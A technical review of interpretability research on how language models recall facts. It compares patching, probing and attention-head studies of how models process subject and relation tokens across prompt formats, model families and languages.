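Agarwal created that conflict by changing both parts of the fact at once. The receiver is "The capital of France is" and the donor is "The official language of Japan is". In Llama-3.2-3B, it goes as follows:

1. The model runs on the donor prompt, and Agarwal saves the state of "is" at layer 14.
2. The model runs on the receiver prompt up to the same layer, where the saved state replaces the state of "is".
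3. The layers above continue as usual. The final token can still attend to "France", whose state the patch has not touched.
4. The model typically answers "French".

"French" is not the correct answer to either prompt. It combines the donor's relation with the receiver's subject, so at layer 14 the state of "is" held "official language" but little that identified Japan. When Agarwal repeats the patch at layer 26, the model typically answers "Japanese". By then the donor's final token had taken in the information it needed from "Japan", and the few remaining layers don't restore France as the subject. The crossover is at layer 18 in this model, and in all four models it falls within two layers of the subject onset.

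Agarwal calls the late outcome an entity win, using "entity" to mean the subject. The label is slightly misleading because "Japanese" is the donor's complete answer. If only the subject had moved across, the model would combine Japan with the receiver's relation and answer "Tokyo". Late in the model, even donors from unrelated prompts replaced the output in up to 92% to 97% of cases, as one would expect if the final token's state by then contained a nearly finished prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the relation takes control before the answer does, but it can't show a stage at which the subject alone is in control.

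The result in the middle layers helps show where the model selects the attribute. At the best layer for each model, the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject in 79% to 86% of cases and copied the donor's answer in at most 11%. In the example, the model answers "French" even though it read "France" after "The capital of". The state of "France" therefore can't contain only Paris, unless the model used it just to identify the country and looked up the language at the final token. Either way, the model can still select the attribute at the final token when the relation comes first. This doesn't show that it normally does, because "Paris" could already have been available at "France" and the patch could have overridden it.

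### Patching the subject's own token

To rule out the possibility that the model doesn't process the subject until its late onset, Agarwal compared two patches on 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation and different subjects. In the early and middle layers, replacing the state of the subject's token ("France" with "Japan") changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while replacing the final token's state changed it only about 2.4% of the time. In the late layers, the final-token patch succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases and the subject-token patch in 2% to 4%. The switch happened within two layers of the subject onset in every model.

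Exchanging the state of a one-word subject in the lowest layers is almost guaranteed to succeed, because the model has done little processing and the exchange is close to typing a different word. The more informative finding is that the subject's token stays decisive until layer 18 or later, then quickly loses its influence. By that point, the necessary information has reached the final token.

This test can't show whether the transplanted state of "Japan" holds a broad set of facts about Japan or already holds "Tokyo". Both prompts ask for a capital, so the patched model would answer "Tokyo" in either case. Separating these possibilities requires moving a subject's state between prompts that ask for different relations.

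### How far the ordering extends

All eight of Agarwal's templates put the relation first, followed by the subject and "is". The relations are "The capital of", "The official language of", "The past tense of", "The present participle of", "The plural of", "The opposite of", "The comparative form of" and "The chemical symbol for". Only 78 of the 171 prompts require facts about the world (capitals, languages and chemical symbols). The other 93 require word forms or opposites, with a word such as "walk" or "cat" as the subject.

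This leaves open whether the relation takes control first because it comes first in the text. The template comparison in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* suggests that text order isn't the whole cause, since the relation took control first even when the subject came first in the prompt. But that study used a different method and a different kind of cloze prompt, so it supports the finding that the relation takes control before the subject, but not the specific layer numbers.

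The same measurement could give a very early onset for subject-first prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" merely because they end in the words of the relation. "France's capital is" would be a fairer comparison because it ends in "is", as Agarwal's prompts do.

Agarwal did not test question-answer prompts, longer contexts, or free-form reasoning, so the ordering remains a hypothesis for these. The models were also small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the model combines subject and relation at the "?" or the "A" of a question-answer prompt, patching only at the colon would show the relation and answer arriving closer together, or at the same layer, even though the model still processed them in the same order. Patching those intermediate tokens as well would show whether this happens. Agarwal also patched only between prompts of the same format. Copying the final state of a question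 about Japan's language into "The capital of France is" would test whether questions and statements leave the same relation signal at the final token.

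## Whether a relation read first changes what the subject token holds

In "The capital of France is", the model could select "Paris" at the token "France" or at the final token, "is". Agarwal's patching experiments showed that the model can still select the answer at the final token when the relation comes first, but not that it normally does.

### What each possibility predicts

Three experiments could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers can read the state of "France" directly, by projecting it onto the vocabulary or using a probe. They can also copy that state into a neutral prompt that doesn't ask about capitals or anything else, and let the model continue. Or they can stop "France" from attending to "capital" while still letting "is" attend to both words.

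| Measurement | If the model extracts the answer at "France" | If it extracts the answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or vocabulary projection at "France" | "Paris" scores higher after "The capital of" than after "The currency of" | "Paris" scores about the same after both |
| Copying the state of "France" into a neutral prompt | The model tends to produce "Paris" if the state came from the capital prompt and "euro" if it came from the currency prompt | The model produces "France", or the same general facts about it, in both cases |
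| Blocking attention from "France" to "capital" | The probability of "Paris" falls | The probability of "Paris" hardly changes |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A probe can learn that "France" goes with "Paris" from the name, so only the difference in its results between relations is informative, and later layers may never use what the probe finds. The knockout is ambiguous because the only information that passes from "France" to "is" might be that the prompt is about a capital. Blocking that transfer would then lower the probability of "Paris" even though the model extracted the answer at the final token.

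### A year placed before the subject

Niwa and colleagues ran the knockout and a version of the patch, but put a year, rather than a relation, before the subject. They took their facts from TempLAMA, a dataset built from Wikidata that pairs each subject and relation with years from 2010 to 2020. Every query had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They kept a subject only if its answer changed over time and the model got at least two of the different answers right. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama.

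Blocking the subject's attention to the year, nine layers at a time, lowered the probability of the correct answer most in the early-to-middle layers. Blocking the final token's attention to the year lowered it from the middle layers onward. The relation words in between had much less effect when blocked. So the year reaches the answer by two routes, one through the subject and one directly to the final token.

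The subject's state changes with the year, and the change is mostly specific to that subject. Niwa and colleagues tested whether "In 2010" changes the state of every name in the same way. They took the average difference between the states for two years, measured on other subjects, and added it to the subject's state. This recovered at most 10% of the gap in scores between the two years' answers, whereas the subject's actual state for the right year recovered 24% to 38%.

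To measure the strength of each route, they blocked every later position from reading the year at all layers, then opened only the subject, only the final token, or both. They scored each run by the correct answer's margin over the answer for another year. The gains from the two routes were nearly additive, with their sum within 5% of the gain from opening both in three models and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. With both routes open, the models kept 69% to 90% of the year's full effect. Among queries where at least one route helped, both did in 73% to 82%, or 42% to 66% under a stricter threshold.

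How much of the year's effect came through the subject depended on the relation, even within one model and one sentence pattern. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for the political or other position a person held, but only 20% to 46% for the sports team a person played for.

This is the best evidence that words read before a subject can narrow what its state holds in a way that affects the answer. It only partly applies to relations, because the relation came after the subject and the final token still used it to choose among the subject's attributes. Swapping the relation changed which attention heads read the subject's state. When Niwa and colleagues removed the information that the most relation-sensitive 10% of heads took from that state, the model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, versus 8% to 12% for comparable random heads.

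A year also restricts the subject differently than a relation does. "In 2010" limits the facts about Ronaldo to that year, but his club, home and salary at the time could all still be useful. "The capital of" makes everything about France except one city irrelevant. A model might narrow the subject to a year as part of enrichment without ever narrowing it to a relation.

The year can affect the answer through the subject token only if it comes before the subject, because the causal mask hides later words. Moving the year after the subject should therefore remove this route, but Niwa and colleagues could not test this cleanly in English. If the answer has to stay at the end, moving the year changes the construction or produces a sentence that people rarely write, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo in 2010 played for". A change in the results could then be a reaction to odd input. They concluded that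 the test needs a language in which both orders are natural. This is less of a problem for relations, because "France's capital" and "the capital of France" are both ordinary English.

### The same word after different openings

Comparing a word's hidden state after a question with its state after a plain sentence can be a misleading way to test whether the question changed it, as Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) show in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained linear probes to read properties of a word, such as its last letter, from the hidden states of 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. No word appeared in both the training and the test data.

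In the main runs, the probe read the last letter from the tokens of "cat" more accurately in "The last letter of the word 'cat' is" than in "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence". The gain was about 6 percentage points and appeared in all 16 models. The models seem to prepare the answer at the word because they have already processed the question.

But the two prompts also differ in the words before "cat", so a follow-up with criteria fixed in advance added a prompt that puts the word first, "In the word "cat", the last letter is". Because "cat" comes before the question in this prompt, any difference from the plain sentence at its tokens must come from replacing "The" with "In the".

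| Property | Question first minus word first | Models with a gain | Word first minus plain sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +2.1 points | 11 of 16 | +4.1 points |
| Most frequent letter | +1.9 points | 15 of 16 | +2.0 points |
| First letter | +0.7 points | 11 of 16 | −1.4 points |
| Word length | +8.9 points | 16 of 16 | +6.3 points |

These figures come from the last token of the word. For the last letter, the question's advantage shrank to 2 points and was no longer statistically reliable, while changing the opening alone added 4 points. For the most frequent letter, the question helped in 15 models, but no more than the irrelevant change of opening did. Acharya and colleagues counted the test as failed for both letters and concluded that their original finding reflected sensitivity to the preceding words.

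Word length fits this pattern less well. The question-first prompt beat the word-first prompt in every model, and the gap was larger than the effect of the opening. When the probe averaged over all the word's tokens instead of using only the last, the two effects were about equal (7.7 and 7.8 points). Length was not one of the properties named in the main criterion, so this result is only a lead. In a plain sentence, about 70% of what the probes could read about a word's letters was already in the token embedding, the vector a model starts from before any layer runs. The probes could read almost nothing about the word's length beyond what could be inferred from its letters. A question can add little to information already in the embedding, but it has more room to matter if the model has to work the answer out.

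Facts such as France's capital are probably closer to length than to letters in this respect, since the early MLP layers build them up at the subject. The null result for letters is therefore only weak evidence about facts, but the same experimental design still applies. A gain at "France" after "The capital of", compared with a plain sentence, can't be attributed to the relation until someone has checked how much an irrelevant change of opening would change the same state. The probes are also only correlational, because Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information the probes read.

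### Two-hop prompts

Some prompts contain a relation-first phrase inside a longer phrase. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom researchers call the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. If a model extracts an answer at the subject when the relation comes first, it should represent Lennon at "Imagine".

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for him there with Patchscopes, a method similar to the neutral-prompt test above. They copied the state of "Imagine" into the place of an "x" at the end of a list of short descriptions (such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"). The model then continued the text, in effect describing whatever the state represented. They tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families.

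For queries that the models answered correctly, the bridge entity could be decoded from the state at the last token of the inner phrase in 46% to 75% of cases. In the models with 32 to 40 layers, it first appeared there between layers 5 and 9 on average. The final answer could be decoded from the last token of the prompt in 71% to 86% of cases, and it appeared several layers later than the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model first solves the inner phrase at that phrase's position, then passes the result on.

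This looks like extraction at the subject, but it isn't proof, for two reasons. First, "Imagine" and John Lennon are so closely linked that ordinary enrichment would put Lennon among the facts at "Imagine" whatever the prompt asked. Second, the main experiments compare queries the model got right with queries it got wrong, rather than comparing different relations, such as "The performer of Imagine" and "The genre of Imagine". Biran and colleagues did remove queries the model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where it still said Yoko Ono after "The spouse of Imagine is". But that filter only removes links between the song and the final answer, so the link between the song and the bridge, Lennon, remains.

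The search also gave each query many chances to succeed. They copied the state from each layer into every layer of the neutral prompt and sampled three continuations each time, or about 3,000 per query in a 32-layer model, and counted the query as a success if any one of them was correct. They regard their decoding results as a lower bound on what the states encode, which is fair, but with so many attempts, a baseline from an unrelated relation would be useful.

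Their causal evidence is better. They copied the state of "Imagine" from a later layer back into an earlier layer of the same prompt, then let the model continue, which gave that state extra layers of processing. For queries where the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, some choice of layers corrected the answer in 32% to 66% of cases. So the content of the state at the inner phrase does affect the answer. However, these figures count the best pair of layers for each query, and the extra processing could help by adding information about the song as well as by extracting its performer.

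Later work suggests the broader reading. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using natural-language questions with up to four hops. At the subject's last token, they could often decode every entity in the chain, including the final answer. In two-hop questions on GPT-J, the final answer appeared there slightly before the bridge entity (at layer 3.8 against 4.4 on average, before filtering out noisy outputs). With four hops in Llama 3, the final answer appeared at the question's last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did at the subject, under every filter they tried. A strict step-by-step computation can't produce that order. They propose that the early layers recall a wide range of related facts, and that attention in deeper layers selects from them.

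If that is right, finding Lennon at "Imagine" is partly a sign of enrichment. Even a clean result on two-hop prompts would not settle the one-hop case. In a two-hop prompt, the model needs Lennon as an input to the next step, but in a one-hop prompt like "The capital of France is", it doesn't need Paris before the final token.

### A question placed before a list

The clearest causal result comes from a list-selection task rather than factual recall. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists such as "Printer, Highlighter, Ukulele, Chair, Mirror, Locket" and asked which item was a musical instrument. The model was right about 99% of the time whether the question came before or after the list.

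When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads, acting at the end of the prompt, encoded the category the question asked for and attended to the matching item. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied that encoded category from one prompt into another, the model picked the item that fitted the copied category in 86% of cases. When the question came first, copying the category hardly ever worked.

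When the question came first, each item's state held a mark showing whether the item matched. To remove the mark, the researchers replaced each item's states at all layers with states for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first and stayed at 96% when it came last. They then planted the mark on a wrong item. When they patched the early and middle layers, the model chose that item regardless of both the question in its prompt and the one they had copied in.

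Changing the order of a prompt can move a decision from the final token to the earlier tokens, even when the task, model and accuracy stay the same. The model also used both mechanisms at once. Heads still encoded the category in question-first prompts, and when Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted this encoding into a question-last prompt, it worked in 40% of cases.

The list result makes it considerably more plausible that models extract the answer at the subject token in relation-first prompts, but it doesn't show this directly because the tasks differ. Deciding whether a ukulele is an instrument is a yes-or-no judgement about a word in the prompt, while recall has to produce a new word, such as "Paris", that isn't in the prompt. Judging each item as it is read is also useful in a list, because the model has to compare the items later.

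### The experiment that would settle it

A search found no study that measures what the subject token holds about ordinary facts under both word orders. Geva and colleagues split their queries by order but measured what the final token reads, and *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* compared templates in both orders at the last position. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult, and the work above already contains most of its parts.

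It would start from subjects for which the model knows at least two attributes, each with a prompt in both orders: "The capital of France is" and "France's capital is", "The currency of France is" and "France's currency is". All of them would follow the same neutral opening, to avoid the first-position bias. Let $z_q(a)$ be the score that the vocabulary projection of the state of "France" gives to answer $a$ when the words before it ask for relation $q$. The quantity of interest is

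$$D = \big[z_{\text{capital}}(\text{Paris}) - z_{\text{currency}}(\text{Paris})\big] + \big[z_{\text{currency}}(\text{euro}) - z_{\text{capital}}(\text{euro})\big]$$

If the state of "France" doesn't depend on the relation, $D$ is zero. If each relation raises the score of its own answer, $D$ is positive. A change of opening that raises or lowers all the scores by the same amount cancels out, which removes the simplest form of the problem in the letter study. But "capital" can still make every city name more likely, so the same sum for "Tokyo" and "yen", also measured at "France", must be subtracted from $D$. In subject-first prompts, the causal mask makes $D$ exactly zero, so they are a useful check on the code.

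A positive $D$ would show that the subject token holds information about the relation. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher would replace the states of "France" in "The capital of France is", at all layers, with its states after words that don't mention a capital, such as "The people of". The list experiment tests for the mark in the same way. If the probability of "Paris" doesn't change, the model's answer didn't depend on the relation information at "France", and the three-step account holds for both orders.

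If the probability falls, the subject token either extracted the answer or passed on the relation. Copying the state of "France" from "The capital of France" into "The currency of France is" would help distinguish these cases. If the copied state has been narrowed down to Paris, the model should struggle to recover "euro", but if it holds the usual facts about France plus the information that the prompt concerns capitals, the model should still be able to answer "euro", perhaps with some interference.

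The last part is the four-way knockout that Niwa and colleagues applied to years, with "capital" in place of the year. Only "France" can read "capital", only "is" can, both can, or neither can. Years and lists both turned out to involve two mechanisms at once, so measuring how much each contributes makes more sense than looking for a single site. The results for years also suggest that these contributions will differ between relations. If so, an average over all of CounterFact would hide most of the interesting variation. For "Q: What is the capital of France? A:", the knockout also needs conditions for "?" and "A".

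## Attention heads and MLP layers that serve several formats

A model can use the same attention heads and MLP layers for two prompts even when information moves through different positions in each. An attention head computes its weights anew for every prompt, so a head that attends to "France" as the first word of "France's capital is" can also attend to it as the fourth word of "The capital of France is". If the same heads and MLP layers supply the answer in every format, an explanation of recall in one format could also apply to the others.

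### How hard each component pushes toward a word

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributes to the model's preference for a word. A logit is the score a word gets before the softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. To compute it, the model compares the final token's last state with a stored vector for the word. That state is the sum of everything the heads and MLP layers have added, so the logit is a sum too. Leaving out the final normalisation,

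$$\mathrm{logit}(w) = \sum_{c} o_c \cdot u_w$$

where $o_c$ is what component $c$ added at the final token and $u_w$ is the stored vector for word $w$. (The token's initial vector counts as one of the components.) Each term is one component's push toward the word. The extraction rate counted a layer only if the answer came top in its output, whereas this method also registers a small push from a head that favours other words.

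Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, split each head's push by source token. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so its push toward a word is one as well:

$$o_h \cdot u_w = \sum_k A_k\,(v_k \cdot u_w)$$

Here $A_k$ is the attention weight that the final token gives to position $k$, and $v_k$ is what the head would pass on from that position. For example, Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, was given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One head in layer 22 added 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" by reading the name and 1.03 by reading the relation words. The relation words alone led the head to raise the logit of "games" slightly more than that of "basketball". "Basketball" came first only when the contribution from the name was included.

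Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) point out in *InversionView* that the method suits only components that act directly on the output. A head whose output is mainly input for a later head may not appear to promote any sensible word, even if the answer depends on that head. The method also misses subject enrichment, which reaches the final token only through attention.

### Facts that add up

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations and kept only those for which the answer ranked among the model's ten most likely words. The answer usually ranked first. They sorted the attention heads by where their push toward the answer came from. On average over a relation's prompts, a subject head for that relation gets more than ten times as much of its push from the subject as from the relation words, and a relation head gets more than ten times as much from the relation words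 as from the subject. All other heads are mixed.

| Component | Reads from | Words it raises | Share of the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Subject | Facts about the subject, whatever the relation | 18% |
| Relation heads | Relation words | Many possible answers to the relation, whatever the subject | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both kinds, often with the right answer ahead | 27% |
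| MLP layers at the final token | Final token's own state | Many possible answers to the relation | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that pushed against the answer.

On this account, the model recalls a fact by addition. Some components raise everything it associates with France, others raise capitals in general, and "Paris" wins because it is the word that both groups raise. Invented numbers for "France's capital is" show how this can work when no component favours "Paris" by itself:

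| Component (invented example) | Paris | French | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | **2.5** | 0.0 |
| Relation head | 1.0 | 0.0 | **1.5** |
| Mixed head | 1.0 | **1.2** | 0.5 |
| MLP layers | 0.8 | 0.0 | **1.0** |
| Total | **4.8** | 3.7 | 3.0 |

If "Paris", "French" and "Rome" were the only three words, the softmax would give them probabilities of about 67%, 22% and 11%. Without the relation head and the MLP layers, "French" would score higher than "Paris", 3.7 to 3.0.

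The model's outputs show signs of this. After "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its three likeliest words were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris", which are the answer, another country and another fact about the tower. Subject heads also raised the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where it is useless. To test the relation heads, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the top five heads' outputs between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. For sports, this did no harm on average, so those heads can't have contained much information about the particular player. For countries, the right answer's lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

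How much each group of attention heads and the MLP layers contribute varies considerably by relation. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the output in turn and measured the rise in the model's loss, which grows as the probability of the right answer falls. For sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by 17%, and removing the MLP layers raised it by 483%. For the main nutrient in a food, removing the subject heads raised it by 191%, and removing the relation heads raised it by 11%. The researchers also acknowledge that the boundaries between head types are somewhat arbitrary, especially for mixed heads.

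This differs from the three-step account, in which the final token uses the relation to choose what to extract. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attended to the subject more when the prompt asked for a matching attribute, all for facts about countries. The selection mostly happened in the sum at the final token.

### What a new word order should change

If a model recalls facts by adding up separate contributions, the same heads should contribute when the word order changes. In "The capital of France is", the subject heads would read "France" from its new position, the relation heads would read "capital" from an earlier one, and the total at "is" would still favour "Paris". The same should happen in a question-answer prompt, except that the total would form at the colon.

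The causal mask complicates this prediction because a token can only receive information from tokens before it. In the tested prompts, the relation words came after the subject and had often picked up information about it. This mattered more in the larger Pythia-6.9B, where a relation head in layer 26 raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation words from attending to the subject, the head went back to raising the same set of sports for every player. A relation-first prompt blocks this attention automatically, since "capital" can't attend to a "France" that comes later. Heads like this one would then have to get information about the subject from the subject's own token or a later one.

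The opposite change could happen at the subject. In a subject-first prompt, the relation comes after "Michael Jordan", so a subject head reads the same content from the name whatever the relation is and can vary only how much weight it gives the name. Some of its unhelpful promotion of "basketball" therefore follows from the word order. When "The home country of" comes first, the hidden state at the name could already favour "USA". If subject heads still promoted "basketball" just as strongly in that order, it would be good evidence that the relation hadn't narrowed the subject's hidden state.

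None of these studies has checked whether the same attention heads and MLP layers serve several formats. The 106 prompts used by Chughtai and colleagues cover ten relations, all in the form "Fact:", subject, relation, as in "Fact: England has the capital city of". They found the same three head types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, but with two of the same templates, and they leave paraphrases and other prompt formats to future work. They also warn that dividing a head's effect on the answer between subject and relation could mislead in longer prompts, where a model may store information on tokens in between, such as "?" and "A" in a question-answer prompt.

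### Heads that carry the task in demonstrations and instructions

Researchers have tested more directly whether models use the same heads for different prompts for one task, but they compared prompts that show examples of the task with prompts that describe it in words, rather than comparing word orders or question formats.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used function vectors to compare demonstrations with instructions. A function vector is taken from attention heads, or from the final token, and makes a model perform a task when added to its activations in another run. To build one for capitals from demonstrations, they started with prompts that list countries with their capitals and end in a new country. They averaged each head's output at the final token over the prompts the model got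 right. They then shuffled the capitals among the countries and scored each head by how much the probability of the right answer rose when they put its average output into a shuffled prompt. A task's function vector is the sum of the average outputs, for that task, of the 20 heads that scored highest across tasks.

For instructions, they replaced the examples with a short description such as "Map a country to its capital city:", and replaced the spoiled examples with random tokens, ordinary text or instructions for other tasks. They used 50 datasets and focused on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Adding the instruction vectors to a bare query about a third of the way through the model's layers raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

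The heads chosen on instructions mostly differed from those chosen on demonstrations. Of the 20 heads in each set, 7 appeared in both in the two 3B models and only 4 in the two 8B models. This is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Davidson and colleagues then combined heads chosen on one kind of prompt with those heads' outputs recorded on the other. Accuracy fell with both combinations, but usually less with heads chosen on instructions and outputs from demonstrations. Adding the vectors from both kinds of prompt generally beat adding one. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from making a larger change to the model's activations rather than from new information.

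Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, reached a different result by projecting each head's output onto the vocabulary and choosing heads whose closest words describe the task instead of the answer. One head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "cities" and "towns" for both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its ten closest words is on a list of terms for the task, and for a prompting style if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts.

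In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main one of 13 models, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared between instructions and examples across 17 tasks. To test whether the heads' outputs were interchangeable, Yang and colleagues averaged them over one kind of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into the bare prompt "Japan:", which gives no hint of the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as currencies, did not. Inserting the outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task.

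### Why the two overlap figures can both be right

Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and analysed prompts that the model answered correctly, so differences in model or accuracy don't explain the gap between 4 of 20 heads and 73%.

The two studies differ most in how they select heads. Davidson and colleagues kept heads that restored the right answer in a corrupted prompt, regardless of what words their output resembled. Yang and colleagues kept heads whose output reads as a description of the task, even if a head has little effect on the answer by itself. A head can easily pass one test and fail the other. Yang and colleagues accept that their method would miss any task representation that doesn't project onto recognisable words, and they regard function vectors as a separate mechanism.

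The results also depend on how each study counts heads. One study compared two fixed sets of 20 heads, chosen across many tasks, so a head in 21st place counts as absent. The other compared sets of variable size, chosen separately for each task with a low threshold, so a head that passes on one prompt in ten counts fully. The 73% would probably change with a different threshold, and Yang and colleagues call their thresholds heuristic.

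The same head can also produce different outputs in different prompts. The layer 16 head that gave words for cities in the capitals task gave words for companies when the task was to name a product's maker, so finding the same head in two prompts shows little until someone compares its outputs. The swap into "Japan:" is therefore stronger evidence than the 73%. It also answers the objection that the heads merely copy "city" from the prompt, since "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" doesn't contain that word. In Davidson and colleagues' shared heads, outputs for demonstrations and instructions were less alike than outputs for short and long instructions, but grew more alike in later layers.

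Lexical task heads look a lot like the relation heads described in 2023. The top relation head for "Fact: England has the capital city of" ranked "city" and "cities" first and "London" eighth. The studies used different models, so it is unknown whether these are the same kind of head. They also disagree about how such heads help. In the additive account, each component contributes independently, but Yang and colleagues found that strengthening the lexical task heads increased both the number of later heads that promoted the right answer and how strongly those heads promoted it. Direct logit attribution doesn't measure such indirect effects, so the independence in the 2023 results may partly reflect the method.

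Yang and colleagues also attribute some failures to weak activation. Prompts that got the right answer activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. Scaling up the heads' average output fixed some of the failed prompts. This suggests that two prompts with different word order or question format could use the same heads, but one could do worse because it activates them more weakly. Comparing only which heads take part would miss this difference.

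None of these experiments compares subject-first with relation-first prompts. "Korea: Seoul; Japan:" and "The capital city of Japan is" differ in whether they show the task or name it, but both give the information about the task before "Japan". Davidson and colleagues' prompts also put the examples or the instruction before the query. For most tasks, Yang and colleagues' instructions combine one relation-first cloze prompt with several that end in "Q: Japan A:". The 73% figure pools these prompts, so it doesn't compare cloze with question-answer prompts either. Neither study included a prompt like "Japan's capital is".

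### Relation signals in single heads

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation in sentences more varied than the few, uniform templates above. They gave a chat model a sentence with two names blanked out, asked it to fill in the blanks, and recorded what each attention head added just before the model produced the second name. They then trained a linear probe on five examples of each of five relations to identify which relation a sentence expressed. The test covered 16 relations and four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

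The probe was right in 90% to 91% of cases when it was given each head's contribution separately, against 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 75% to 87% on the attention layers' total output, so summing the heads obscures some of the information. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probe was given only what each head had read from the last token of the first name. Most of the usable relation signal therefore reached the answer's position from other tokens. The 65% doesn't show that the model had narrowed its information about the subject to what the relation calls for, because a name can limit the options by itself (a person may have a child, but not a capital).

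The probe works on varied sentences, which suggests that heads carry a relation signal that doesn't depend on one wording. But the evidence covers a single chat prompt, which shows the whole sentence before the model writes the subject, so the model has always seen the relation by then. Popovič and Färber also stress that their scores for individual heads and tokens explain the probe's decisions, not the model's.

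### When the model family and the format change together

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) measured how many attention heads carry factual recall in two families of models by disabling heads one by one, starting with those whose removal did the most damage, until accuracy on single-word facts had fallen by 80%. In the three Pythia models, this took disabling between 4 and 135 heads, depending on the model and the set of facts. In all three Qwen2.5 models it took only one, according to the main results, though the text elsewhere gives eight for the smallest.

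Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the component that reads information from earlier tokens. Disabling one shared component in Qwen2.5 therefore cuts off several heads. But he gave the Pythia models cloze prompts and the Qwen2.5 models question-answer prompts, so the gap of 1 against 135 could come partly from the format. The results don't show how much. He lists training data, tokenizer and training recipe as other differences between the families, but doesn't mention prompt format.

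In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in the first layer, and a head in that layer also mattered most in an unrelated task about keeping track of names in a sentence. Disabling the critical head may therefore stop the model from reading the prompt properly, whatever the task. The number of heads needed also depended on the facts tested: Pythia-6.9B needed 4 heads for the full set of facts it knew and 93 for the easier facts that all three Pythia models knew. Separating the effects of architecture and format would require testing both model families on the same facts, as cloze prompts and as questions.

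## Languages with different word orders

English speakers can say either "France's capital" or "the capital of France", but in many languages one order is much more natural. The usual Japanese prompt is "Furansu no shuto wa", literally "France's capital" plus a particle that marks the topic, and putting "capital" first would sound wrong. Arabic normally puts "capital" before "France". Comparing such languages therefore lets researchers study recall in both orders without writing odd sentences.

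Linguists' word-order labels don't reliably indicate whether a sentence mentions the subject of a fact before or after the relation. The labels describe the order of grammatical subject (S), verb (V) and object (O). English is SVO, Turkish and Japanese are SOV, and Arabic is often VSO. In "The capital of France is Paris", the grammatical subject is "the capital of France", while the subject of the fact is France. Chinese is SVO like English but puts "France" before "capital", and Persian is SOV like Japanese but puts "capital" first.

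A language's word order affects where the answer appears in a sentence. In a verb-final language, the ordinary sentence for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" puts "Warsaw" before the verb, so a model that reads from left to right would have to produce "Warsaw" before reading the verb that states the relation.

### Eleven languages, three models

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al., 2024, revised 2025) studies three models in English and ten other languages. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only, like GPT-2. The third, mT5 (3.7 billion), has an encoder that processes the whole prompt without a causal mask before a decoder generates the answer, so the state of "France" can depend on relation words that come after it.

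The prompts came from MPARAREL, a machine translation of the ParaRel cloze patterns into 45 languages (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*). Native speakers checked half of the templates in 11 languages. On average, they judged 16% of those wrong and corrected another 20%.

mT5 can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, so it could use every template. For the decoder-only models, Fierro and colleagues kept only templates that end with the attribute, which removes the ordinary verb-final sentence in Turkish, Japanese or Korean and leaves paraphrases. They then kept only the facts that each model completed correctly:

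| Language | Clause order | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | SVO | 1,812 | 2,332 | 1,543 |
| Spanish | SVO | 1,380 | 1,913 | 1,192 |
| Vietnamese | SVO | 1,646 | 779 | 993 |
| Russian | SVO | 830 | 1,680 | 683 |
| Ukrainian | SVO | 213 | 1,244 | 456 |
| Turkish | SOV | 418 | 799 | 1,058 |
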